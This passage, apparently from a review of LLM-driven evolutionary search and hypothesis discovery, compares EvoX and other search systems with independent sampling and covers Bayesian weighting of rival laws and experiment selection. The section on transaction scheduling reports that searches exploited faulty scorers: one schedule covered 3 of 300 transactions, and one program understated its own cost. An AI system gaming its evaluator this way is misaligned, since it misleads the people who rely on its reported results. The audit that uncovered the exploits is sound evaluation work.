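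Code rewriting may not explain all of the gain. In the last row of the table, the new code was never successfully used, yet two of the three runs still found the smaller batch. A human-written rule to try a decrease after a failed increase might have led to it too. Qu and Lu acknowledge that three runs on one benchmark are too few. The rewriting sessions also use extra model calls.

The evidence for EvoX is broader. Its search rule specifies which earlier program to revise, which others to show as inspiration, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a structural change or an unrestricted revision. In a run of up to 100 programs, EvoX checks progress after every ten. If the best score has barely improved, GPT-5 writes a new rule using a summary of the archive and a record of how earlier rules performed. EvoX keeps the archived programs when the rule changes.

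The record gives each rule a score J:

J = (s₂ − s₁) log(1 + s₁) / √W

where s₁ and s₂ are the best program scores before and after the rule's period of use, and W is the number of programs in that period. The logarithm gives more credit for improvements from a high starting point, where further gains are usually harder. A rise from 0.7 to 0.8 counts about 31 per cent more than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

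Liu and colleagues describe an EvoX run that designed a filter for a noisy signal. The filter had to follow the signal closely, remove noise, react quickly and avoid false changes of direction. The search began by choosing parents at random and stalled at simple moving averages. At program 20 it switched to refining the best program, which did not help. At program 40 it began combining programs that were good at different goals, which soon raised the score by 0.119. At program 60 it turned to neglected parents and structural changes, which added 0.056, and at program 90 it returned to small refinements, which added 0.022. Exploring therefore brought gains in the middle of the run and exploiting at the end, an order that a fixed ratio of the two would not have produced.

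The final score was 34 per cent higher than that of a search that chose parents at random throughout, but that is a weak baseline, so the comparisons with other systems are more informative. On 172 programming problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5 out of 100, while the best of three rivals had 56.2. On the mathematical problems the margins were often tiny, and with GPT-5, EvoX tied with GEPA at 2.6359 on packing circles into a square. On one task about copying data between clouds, choosing parents at random was enough for large improvements with Gemini 3 Pro. The budget of 100 covers scored programs but not the extra calls that write new rules.

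*AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system with no fixed rule, where a coding agent decides during the run which candidates to revisit and which directions to abandon. However, giving an agent its whole history can hinder it. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), single agents and teams all stopped improving as their histories grew. Progress resumed when the researchers deleted the histories and restarted the team from its best candidate. Across four tasks, this improved results by up to 15 per cent over parallel agents and up to 39 per cent over a single agent.

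### When novelty helps

All these methods assume that a search can fail for lack of variety. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, tested that assumption by running 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop. The eight tasks were two versions each of route planning, prompt writing, equation discovery and designing rules for packing items into bins. Every search ran for 30 generations at a temperature of 0.7, and together they produced about 72,000 proposals.

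A proposal's novelty was its distance from the most similar earlier solution. For routes, the distance was the share of connections between cities that differed, and for equations it was the difference in predictions over a fixed set of inputs. Under these measures, a change of wording does not count as novelty, which avoids one of the faults of temperature.

The best predictor of a search's final score was how often it improved on its own best result, even slightly. This explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without search. For example, Mistral 24B scored 42.8 without search, and GPT-4o scored 53.3. After 30 generations, Mistral 24B had the highest average of all the models, 81.6, and GPT-4o had 77.4. Average novelty did not predict the final score.

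Within a generation, novelty made an improvement more likely when the proposals stayed close together overall, and much less likely when they were widely scattered. When searching for a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually concentrated on one region of good solutions and kept improving. Mistral 7B, which was about as good without search, kept producing novel routes far from the good ones and improved little.

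The link between frequent improvements and a high final score is partly automatic, because a search that keeps beating its best score must finish above where it began. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by replacing a growing share of a good refiner's proposals with those of a model that performed about as well without search but was worse at refining. Results fell sharply on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt writing. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

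The finding is weakest for equations, the task closest to the search for scientific laws. Mistral 7B, whose search wandered on the 60-city route, had the best final score of the 15 models on equations, 91.8, while Mistral 24B scored only 75.2. When the researchers varied the temperature from 0 to 1.3, refining ability correlated strongly with final score on route planning, but the correlation on equations, though positive, was not statistically significant.

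The language models also wrote the constants in their equations, so many of the small improvements may have been slow numerical tuning, as in the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined. Frequent small refinements could have less of an advantage if an inner fit set the constants.

The models are also old, and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek-V3 and several small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. Large structural changes proposed by a current model may work much more often, which would make straying far from the best solutions less risky than it was in these searches.

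## What the search adds over independent sampling

A search that makes thousands of proposals may find its best result simply because it makes so many attempts. To find out what the archive and the selection rules contribute, researchers compare the search with independent sampling on the same budget. The answer depends on how they measure the budget, what the prompt contains, and whether the scorer has faults.

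### Two simple baselines

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the open-source system ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method cost $20 per problem.

One baseline was independent sampling, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to 2,000 separate programs. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generated 20 programs, picked three at random from those that ran, regardless of score, and put them in the next prompt with their results. After ten rounds it started again from scratch.

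Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling, which shows the model earlier programs, won four, tied two and lost three. All three methods found the same bound on the two tied problems. These results are stronger evidence against elaborate selection rules than against revision itself.

The budget covered only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a single run is weak evidence of how well a system performs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search systems 40 times each on several tasks. On the Heilbronn triangle problem, AdaEvolve had the best average result from a single run, but EvoX had the best result across its 40 runs.

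The baselines also did well outside mathematics. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten competitive programming problems, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a search system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but independent sampling beat it in only two.

### The problem and the hints

One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, asks for the lowest bound that a suitable function can give. In the AlphaEvolve version, a program builds the function from fixed polynomials by setting the weight of each. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 this way, and all the search methods lowered the bound to 0.3521.

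Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors and allowed more of them, so that the function could take more shapes. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the search had under the old one. Restricting a problem made the results worse. In circle packing, where the goal is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, all three methods stopped at 2.514 when no radius could exceed 0.1. Without that limit, good solutions reach about 2.636.

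Hints in the prompt can matter as much as the method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints about using circles of different sizes, where to put the large ones, and which optimisation routines to try. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with these hints, and in one of three with a minimal prompt.

The same hints made both baselines slightly worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's usual mistakes, so giving every method the same prompt can still favour one of them. They used the minimal prompt for the main comparison.

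A bad starting point can also hold back every method. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reports that the standard starting program for a problem about sets of integers searches only numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain far larger ones. All the paper's methods reached about 95 per cent of AlphaEvolve's score. A later run reached 99 per cent without the starting program and with a prompt that described the known solution's size and range, but it also used a different language model.

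### Six samples for the price of one proposal

Most comparisons give each method the same number of proposals. But a search prompt includes the program to revise and part of the archive, while an independent sample needs only the task description. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in tokens across 600 logged runs, covering five tasks and three search systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) with GPT-5 mini. An evolved proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, with an average ratio of about six to one.

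They then compared the best scores at equal numbers of proposals and at equal numbers of tokens. A ratio of 1.05 means that evolution's score was 5 per cent better:

| Task | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast (copying data between clouds) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 3.63% |
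| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 0.44% |
| PRISM (scheduling work on language-model servers) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38% |

When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 per cent or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and system, and sampling was slightly ahead on one. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent.

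Although the ratio was six to one, the change of unit reduced the average advantage only from 9 to 7 per cent, because the extra samples rarely found anything better. A small percentage can also be a large gain. On circle packing, 4 per cent is about 0.1 in total radius, while AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on the previous record was about 0.002.

Oved and colleagues point out that their comparison favours sampling. They had 8,000 samples per task, so they stopped each comparison at the number of tokens those samples had used. This cutoff covered only about the first fifth of the evolutionary runs. Scores in those runs were still rising at that point, while sampling had nearly levelled off, so the reported margins over sampling are lower bounds.

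The advantage of evolution over sampling also depends on the language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution outperformed sampling by an average of 30 per cent on the three systems tasks, compared with about 2 per cent with GPT-5 mini. On Cloudcast, the margin with Gemini 2.5 Flash was more than 50 per cent.

### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

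Before the audit, the largest advantage was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling. The task is to order database transactions so that they finish quickly. The score is

1,000,000 / (1 + finishing time)

The task has three workloads of 100 transactions each. The scorer checked that a schedule did not repeat a transaction, but not that it included all of them. AdaEvolve's winning program scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. Its finishing time was 46, which gives a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300, with a finishing time of 227 and a score of 4,386.

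Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and counted the transactions. They scored each run by its best complete schedule and dropped three runs in which every top program used the exploit. AdaEvolve's advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

Only 3 of 120 runs on this task ended with a program that gave an incomplete schedule, but reporting the best of many runs selects such a program. The search also builds later proposals on the exploit, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it. Independent sampling can find a fault in the scorer by chance, but it cannot pass the fault on to later proposals.

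The audit found another exploit on Cloudcast, where the simulator took its prices from data that the program supplied, and one program understated the cost of its own plan. Correcting this reduced EvoX's advantage from 8 to 5 per cent. The audit found no exploits in circle packing or the Heilbronn problem, where the scorers check the finished arrangement directly, so the 23 to 28 per cent margin on Heilbronn is real.

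### How much machinery a search needs

Even where revision helps, a simple rule may be enough. Beck and colleagues' method, Hill Sampling, uses the model to generate 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, keeps the best edit if it is at least as good as that program, and repeats. It has no archive and no mechanism for encouraging variety.

One study compared Hill Sampling with repeated edits of the original program, giving both the same number of model replies. Hill Sampling did clearly better on circle packing and no better on the problem about sets. On the Erdős overlap problem, it had the best single result. The study also tried adding an archive of top programs, separate populations, deliberately varied examples and the output of earlier programs on that problem, but none of these gave a significant improvement. However, it ran each main method only three times per task and did not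 match the number of tokens.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* supports the same conclusion with far more data. A harness is the code around a language model that decides which earlier programs to revise and how to spend the budget. The study tested 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million proposals. Its baseline already revises the best program so far, so the study measures what a more elaborate harness adds to simple revision, not what revision adds to independent sampling.

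No harness was reliably better than this baseline across the 12 combinations. The highest-ranked harness revised the best program 80 per cent of the time and a random earlier one otherwise, but its lead was not significant after correcting for the number of harnesses tested. The full OpenEvolve-style versions ranked last.

### Why long paths favour revision

The case for search is strongest when a good solution needs several improvements, each of which raises the score. Suppose that any one improvement has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing in a reply. An independent sample must contain all of them at once, while a search can keep each one and look for the next. If a proposal costs as much as six samples, the expected costs are:

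| Improvements needed | Independent samples | Proposals in a search | Cost of the search, in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 180 |

Independent sampling takes less compute than search when one or two improvements are needed, but much more when three are needed. The example assumes that the improvements are independent and that the score rises with each one. If the score rises only when all three are in place, search loses its advantage.

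Oved and colleagues explain their results by saying that editing a good program keeps improving it on the Heilbronn problem, while a fresh sample is almost as good on the other tasks. The results from Gideoni and colleagues fit this explanation, since independent sampling reached 0.0334 on Heilbronn, below ShinkaEvolve at 0.0356 and sequential sampling at 0.0365.

However, some of these improvements may come only from better numbers within the programs. In the tuning experiment by Pelleriti and colleagues, one Heilbronn search reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, but a program from the middle of the same run scored 0.886 once its numbers were tuned.

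Whether search beats independent sampling can also depend on the difficulty of the problem. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) compared the two on packing items into bins, with equal numbers of model calls. On easy instances, no search method was significantly better than sampling. On harder ones, a search that combined programs from a stored population won seven comparisons and lost none, while one that only revised earlier winners won five and lost three.

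Better use of the budget could further favour search over independent sampling. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns during a run which candidates to evaluate fully. It matched its baselines' performance with 61 to 89 per cent fewer tokens. A saving that large would offset much or all of a sixfold difference in cost, but it does not by itself show that search beats sampling.

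### Testing a task before choosing a method

When independent sampling stops improving, that does not reliably mean that search will help. In the results from Oved and colleagues, the last doubling of samples gave no improvement on circle packing and a 1.37 per cent improvement on Heilbronn, yet evolution's advantage was far larger on Heilbronn.

A more useful sign is how often the model proposes the right kind of solution. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, tested small open models on three geometric problems, each of which seemed to have one family of good algorithms. A model that rarely proposes an algorithm from that family needs many parallel attempts to find one before revision can refine it, while a model that often proposes one can use most of its compute for revision. At equal compute, revision over several rounds raised scores by up to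 0.12 on a scale where 1 is the best published result, but by only 0.016 in a case where scores were already near their ceiling.

A small trial is the most direct test of whether a task rewards search. A researcher can draw a few hundred independent samples, check that the best ones really do the task, and then spend equal numbers of tokens on editing the best program and on drawing fresh samples. If the edits keep improving and the fresh samples do not, search is probably worth using.

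The trial should be long enough to give a useful indication of the final score. In the study of 30 harnesses, the correlation between scores after 10 per cent of a run and final scores ranged from 0 to 0.47. By the halfway point, it was above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 combinations. Starting 12 runs and stopping the weakest at three checkpoints gave an average score of 85.8 per cent, compared with 84.4 per cent for five full runs of the baseline at the same cost.

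### Does this apply to scientific laws?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, computer systems and machine learning, so applying it to physical laws is largely an inference. A search for a physical law usually uses noisy data and fits the numerical parameters separately, both of which could change the result.

Li directly compares revising earlier equations with independent sampling on 25 problems from LLM-SRBench, with three runs per problem and 100 model calls per run. Revision gave a median error of 0.045 on data outside the fitted range, and independent sampling gave 0.049. Each method found an almost exact fit in 16 of the 75 runs. Asking the model to combine the best parts of several equations did worse, with an error of 0.200 and 11 such fits. Revision prompts are normally longer, so a comparison at equal tokens would probably be more favourable to sampling.

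Li then used a conventional program to combine terms. It collects the terms from 100 independent proposals, adds some generic ones, and looks for a set of up to six that together fit the data well. This gave an almost exact fit in 50 of the 75 runs. Li had used these problems to design the method, but the method also did well on the full benchmark. With Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted accurately on 73.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 49.2 per cent for LLM-SR, and used a tenth as many model calls. The resulting formulas are often long sums that do not match the compact true law, so the method improves prediction more than it improves the identification of laws.

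Other experiments suggest that guidance during the search can help. LLM-SR did far worse on its oscillator problem without repeated revision. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, removing either the tree search or the detailed feedback on each term left the error near 0.3, but removing both raised it to 4.85. Neither experiment gave independent sampling an equal token budget.

Li's method also depends on formulas that are sums of separate terms. The plastic laws in the Scientific Generative Agent's tests, which correct a material's deformation at every time step, are harder to split into such terms. For hypotheses like these, nobody has yet published a comparison of search with independent sampling that gives both the same inner fitting procedure and the same number of tokens.

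## Keeping rival hypotheses and choosing the next experiment

Most of the searches described so far use existing data and return the hypothesis with the best score. If the data cover a narrow range of conditions, many other hypotheses may fit about equally well. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

Suppose the rate of an enzyme reaction depends on C, the concentration of the substance that the enzyme converts. Under one hypothesis the rate is C/(1 + C), which levels off as the enzyme becomes saturated. Under the other it is simply C, which keeps rising:

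| Concentration C | Rate if C/(1 + C) | Rate if C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10 |

If measurements at C = 0.05 have a typical error of 0.005, one reading cannot separate the two laws, and a search that uses that reading to rank them will rank them mostly by noise. A scientist would need about 70 repeats to shrink the error of the average to a quarter of the difference between the laws' predictions. At C = 10, a single crude measurement is enough to tell them apart.

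In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) ran PySR, the symbolic regression program, on fixed data from NewtonBench, a set of tasks based on altered laws of physics. PySR's formulas were numerically accurate on 74.5 per cent of the tasks but had the right form on only 24.1 per cent.

### Weights in place of a winner

A search can keep several structures and give each a weight that changes as data arrive. Bayes' rule sets the weights:

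p(m | D) = p(D | m) p(m) / Σ p(D | m′) p(m′)

Here m is a structure, D is the data, p(m) is the structure's weight before the data, and p(D | m) is the probability of the data if the structure is right. The sum runs over every structure in the pool.

Suppose the two rate laws start with equal weights and a measurement at C = 0.05 gives 0.049. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005, the saturating law then has 49.5 per cent of the weight and the linear law 50.5 per cent. If a second measurement, at C = 10, gives 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the linear law's weight falls to practically zero.

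Most structures also have free parameters. The inner fit described earlier keeps only their best values, whereas p(D | m), known as the marginal likelihood or evidence, averages over all the allowed ones:

p(D | m) = ∫ p(D | m, θ) p(θ | m) dθ

The prior, p(θ | m), is the plausibility of each parameter value before the data were seen. Averaging over this prior penalises flexibility, because a structure that can match many results gives each of them a low probability. Suppose structure A allows any rate from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and structure B allows any rate from 0 to 10 with equal probability. Both can match a measured rate of 0.9, but A gave results near 0.9 ten times the probability that B did. If A and B start with equal weights, A ends up with 91 per cent of the weight and B with 9 per cent.

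The size of the penalty depends on the range of rates someone chose. If B had allowed rates up to 100, its weight would have dropped to 1 per cent, even though its best fit would be just as good.

The integral is often hard to compute. A common shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), needs only the best fit:

BIC = N ln(RSS / N) + k ln N

N is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of squared errors after fitting, and k is the number of parameters. The weight is proportional to exp(−BIC/2). With 15 measurements, an extra parameter has to reduce the squared error by about 17 per cent to keep the weight the same.

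### What an experiment is worth

The weights also help to choose the next experiment. Their entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures the remaining uncertainty about which structure is right. The expected information gain of an experiment is

H before the experiment − average H after it

where the average runs over the results that the current structures predict. For two equally weighted laws, H is 1 bit. In the enzyme example, a measurement at C = 0.05 would remove about 0.04 bits on average, while one at C = 10 would remove almost the whole bit.

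Exploring among experiments is different from exploring among hypotheses. When the goal is a molecule, testing a proposal does both at once. When the goal is a law, trying a new structure takes computing time and leaves the data unchanged, whereas a new measurement takes laboratory time and can change the score of every structure in the pool. The upper-confidence rule favours options that might score well, while expected information gain favours conditions under which the rival structures predict different results, even if nobody is interested in the reaction under those conditions. Expected information gain therefore requires a pool with at least two structures whose predictions differ.

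### The Model Discovery Agent

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) combines these rules with a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the chemistry version, the agent must learn how the rate of a simulated enzyme reaction depends on seven conditions: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the acidity. It starts with three measurements that vary only the main concentration. Its first pool contains nine textbook rate laws and up to twelve proposals from the language model. The program fits every law's parameters and computes the weights from BIC.

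It then looks for the conditions a at which the laws disagree most:

V(a) = Σ p(m) (μₘ(a) − μ(a))²

where μₘ(a) is the rate that law m predicts and μ(a) is the weighted average of all the predictions. For the two laws in the example above, with equal weights, V is 0.0000014 at C = 0.05 and 20.7 at C = 10. Murphy uses this kind of stand-in because estimates of the expected information gain itself are slow and noisy. The chemistry version leaves out measurement error, which in this benchmark grows with the rate, so it may overvalue conditions where the reaction is fast.

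After each measurement, the program refits and reweights the laws and checks the typical error of the leading one. If the error is small enough, the program moves on to the next experiment. Otherwise, it shows the language model where the current laws fail and asks for six new ones. The pool holds at most 24 laws. When one law has more than 90 per cent of the weight and fits well, the program cuts the pool to six, which saves computation but can discard a law that later data would have favoured.

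In one run, on a reaction with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the check failed after 6 measurements and again after 15. One of the laws the model proposed the second time became the leading hypothesis, and the error on new conditions dropped sharply.

The benchmark has 57 reactions, of which nine follow the textbook laws in the starting pool and 48 follow compound mechanisms. A run passes if its law predicts rates under new conditions with an error below 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. After 25 measurements, Murphy's agent passed 78.4 per cent of its runs, compared with 15.8 per cent for LLM-AutoSciLab with the same language model.

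With 15 measurements, the language model's proposals raised the pass rate on the 48 compound reactions by 39.6 percentage points compared with using the nine textbook laws alone. In a test on 12 reactions, choosing experiments by how much the rival hypotheses' predictions differed lowered the squared error by 69 per cent compared with choosing them at random, though the plausible range was wide, from 30 to 87 per cent.

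The margin over LLM-AutoSciLab is harder to interpret. Murphy's agent receives the textbook laws as working code, and Murphy switched off the other system's intermediate rounds of formula fitting. Three examples, each after 15 measurements, show that the better predictor also varied from one reaction to another:

| Hidden law | Murphy's agent | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Simple saturation | Right form, error 0.002 | Right form, error 0.011 |
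| Saturation with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | Right law multiplied by unneeded factors, error 0.033 | Power law in six conditions, error 0.750 |
| Fractal kinetics | Saturating law, error 0.115 | Power law in all seven conditions, error 0.018 |

In fractal kinetics, the rate is proportional to a power of the concentration and never levels off. Murphy's agent settled on a law in which the rate does level off, and failed. LLM-AutoSciLab passed with a formula that included all seven conditions but had exponents close to zero on the three irrelevant concentrations. The same kind of formula did not work for the reaction with an inhibitor.

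In a second domain, the agent learned differential equations for 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. It started with two six-hour records per patient and collected four more, choosing the meals and insulin doses for each from a menu. It then predicted glucose levels under new meals and doses much better than the language model did directly from the data. It also beat SINDYc, a method that finds short equations, and a linear regression on past values. On insulin levels, which are easier to predict, it only tied with those two methods. For one patient, disagreement between structures accounted for 38 per cent of the uncertainty about glucose after two records. After six, it accounted for less than 0.001 per cent, because one structure had 99.81 per cent of the weight.

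The third domain was a set of six simulated neurons, each made by adding an extra mechanism or a textbook current to a standard model of electrical spikes. The channels in a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random. Versions of the agent that modelled this randomness had 71 to 80 per cent less error over the course of learning than versions that ignored it, and both kinds beat direct prediction by the language model. All four versions used the same candidate mechanisms and the same ten experiments, so the difference between them reflects the likelihood, not the choice of experiments.

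A wrong likelihood can also reverse the weights. In a separate test with two candidate neurons, a calculation that ignored the randomness gave more weight to the wrong one once the number of channels fell to about 1,000.

### Disagreement without Bayesian weights

LLM-AutoSciLab also runs experiments where hypotheses disagree, but it does not compute a probability for each hypothesis. A small language model keeps writing hypotheses, which the program groups into families, until new samples stop changing the mix of families. A larger model then names a leading hypothesis, some alternatives and regions worth testing. The program refits the leading hypothesis to random resamples of the data and uses agreement between the fits as its measure of confidence. It chooses experiments that separate the rivals while confidence is low, then switches to ones that improve the leading hypothesis's fit once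 confidence is high.

With GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, LLM-AutoSciLab found the right form for 67.6 per cent of the NewtonBench laws, compared with 24.5 per cent for the best baseline. On a benchmark of gene networks, where the task is to find which genes activate or suppress which others, it recovered 31.1 per cent exactly, compared with 6.7 per cent. The strongest competing methods that choose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many measurements to match its results. Language models prompted directly, with or without code, needed 5.2 to 14.4 times as many.

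On the enzyme reactions, Kabra and colleagues report a success rate of 35.1 per cent for LLM-AutoSciLab and 31.6 per cent for Bayesian experimental design, which chooses among a fixed set of candidate laws. Bayesian experimental design did better on easy reactions (77.8 against 55.6 per cent), but it solved none of the hard ones, while LLM-AutoSciLab solved 42.9 per cent. This would be expected if a fixed set of candidates helps only when it contains the correct law. However, the published percentages are consistent with LLM-AutoSciLab having been tested on 57 reactions and the baselines on only 38, including just three hard ones, so the comparison may not be fair.

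*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) does not use a language model. The task is to work out how a simulated learner makes decisions. The learner repeatedly picks one of several options and either receives a reward or gets nothing. An experiment is a table that sets which options would give a reward at each step. The rival hypotheses are small neural networks, trained with different penalties on complexity so that some are simpler than others. A reader can extract a diagram from each network showing which quantities it stores in memory and what influences them.

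To score an experiment, the program simulates each rival's behaviour and measures how much more probable that behaviour is under that rival than under the others. It then flips entries in the reward table one at a time, keeps every flip that raises the score, and repeats the process from 128 random starting tables. In a test with two learners that adjusted to rewards at different speeds, the best table first rewarded one option, then both, then only the other. It also omitted a single reward partway through, and the same omission appeared in all ten repeats.

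For two kinds of learner, ATLAS recovered the correct diagram in all eight runs after 100 experiments. Random tables took 1,000 experiments. Tables of a kind psychologists commonly use also took 1,000 for one learner and never succeeded for the other.

### Weights without new experiments

Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, start from existing data. Their method, ModelSMC, keeps a population of simulator programs, each weighted in proportion to its marginal likelihood. When a few programs hold most of the weight, the method redraws the population in proportion to the weights, so better programs tend to replace poorer ones. It then either keeps each program unchanged or has a language model revise it. The weight averages over a program's parameters, so the method needs no inner optimisation.

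Keeping a population of programs did not improve the best program ModelSMC found. On a task using real recordings from neurons, its best program had a median loss of 256.0 with a larger population, compared with 243.3 with a population of one and 254.6 for an adapted version of FunSearch. The population of one also had the lowest loss on the other two tasks.

Keeping rival hypotheses lets researchers rank them. Wahl and colleagues sorted 1,445 programs from ten runs on the neuron task by the mechanism each added to a standard model. Programs with an M-type potassium current, which slows a neuron's firing during a long stimulus, ranked first in nine runs. However, Wahl and colleagues also write that programs with only this current had the lowest weights, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking. The M-type current is also in textbooks, so the language model may have recalled it.

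For another task, Wahl and colleagues deleted the part of a kidney simulator that controls the hormone aldosterone and used ModelSMC to find a replacement. The data were real measurements from people on four diets, at five times each. In every run, nearly all the weight went to a narrow family of mechanisms similar to the deleted one. They conclude that the data rule out broad classes of alternatives, but the result could also mean that the language model proposed few good alternatives.

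### When the right law is missing

The weights in a pool always add up to 100 per cent, even if every structure in it is wrong. A weight of 99 per cent therefore means only that a structure is far better than its current rivals. Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised ModelSMC converges on the correct weights as the population grows, but the proof assumes that the likelihoods are exact and that every plausible structure has some chance of being proposed.

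Murphy acknowledges that the agent reserves no weight for laws that nobody has proposed. The weights can also mislead when the language model sets a parameter's range after seeing the data, because a narrow range around a good fit can inflate the evidence for that law. Two nearly identical laws can split the weight, so that each looks weaker than it is.

A missing law can also distort the choice of experiments. Suppose the pool contains only C/(1 + C) and C, but the true rate also depends on temperature. Neither law includes temperature, so changing it does not affect how much their predictions differ, and the disagreement rule gives no reason to vary it. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) examines this kind of failure. One of its examples fits a straight line through the origin to data that do not follow one. Measurements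 farthest from zero best determine the slope, but a program that collects only those can miss a bend closer to zero.

In the computer simulations of *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, artificial scientists who chose their experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. Marina Dubova, the first author, explains in the Santa Fe Institute's *reassessing the scientific method* that the others collected a narrower set of data, so they made fewer observations that challenged their theories and had an "illusion of progress".

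Murphy's chemistry results and those of Éltető and colleagues support the opposite conclusion. The results probably conflict because some systems can change their hypotheses more easily than others. Murphy's agent can add new laws, and ATLAS trains flexible networks from scratch after each experiment. But Murphy's agent adds laws only when the median error is too large, so one surprising measurement among many that fit well may not trigger a change. Adding some random experiments would be a precaution that takes little extra work.

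### Rivals that no experiment can separate

Some mechanisms lead to the same predictions under every available experiment. Chemists can derive the law C/(1 + C) by assuming that the enzyme binds and releases its target very quickly, or by assuming that the amount of bound enzyme stays steady. They cannot determine which assumption is right from rate measurements alone. For this reason, Murphy judges the agent by its predictions rather than by whether it recovers the true mechanism. Murphy also describes, but does not test, a rule that scores an experiment only by how much it would improve the forecasts the user needs. Under that rule, the agent never needs to distinguish between two mechanisms that give the same forecasts.

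The three systems that choose experiments have so far chosen only simulated ones. Kabra and colleagues' simulators return exact values. Murphy's chemistry benchmark adds a 1 per cent error, but repeating a measurement under identical conditions gives the same number, so the agent cannot reduce the error by averaging. In a laboratory, experiments can fail and differ in cost, and the most informative one may be impossible. For example, a researcher cannot make the measurement at C = 10 if the substance does not dissolve at that concentration.

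## Checks that need no laboratory

Laboratory time is scarce, so researchers first use computation to decide which hypotheses deserve it. The available checks differ greatly in what they establish. They are listed here roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof or exact verification | The statement is true in every case it covers | It may be the wrong statement |
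| Held-out data | The hypothesis predicts measurements that the search did not use | It may fail under other conditions |
| Simulator under new conditions | The hypothesis agrees with the simulator where nobody had fitted it | The simulator may differ from nature |
| Learned predictor | The hypothesis resembles earlier examples with the desired property | The prediction may be poor for unfamiliar inputs |
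| Language model's opinion | The hypothesis sounds plausible to the model | The model may find nearly everything plausible |

The order is not strict. Held-out data from the same conditions as the fitted data can miss a fault that one simulation under new conditions would reveal. For example, the Scientific Generative Agent's law for the plasticine-like solid had a low loss, but simulating strong shear would have exposed the mistake in it.

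### What a computer-checked proof settles

In November 2026, OpenAI proved bounds on the number of operations needed to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard algorithm takes about N log N operations for N samples. The proof concerns linear circuits, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that any such circuit needs at least a constant times N√(log N) operations, and that N(log N)^(½ + ε) are enough, where ε can be any small positive number. No experiment could establish the lower limit, because timing existing programs cannot rule out a faster one that nobody has written.

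The proof is in Lean, a programming language whose core checks every logical step. A blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt it on an Apple computer in about four hours and found no unfinished steps and no added assumptions. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement from ½ to ⅓ and tried the same proof, and the check rejected it.

This certainty covers only the statement. The circuit model, for example, ignores the time a computer spends moving data. Maier calculates that, for a million samples, even a perfect implementation would be at most four to five times faster, before allowing for the constants that the theorem leaves open.

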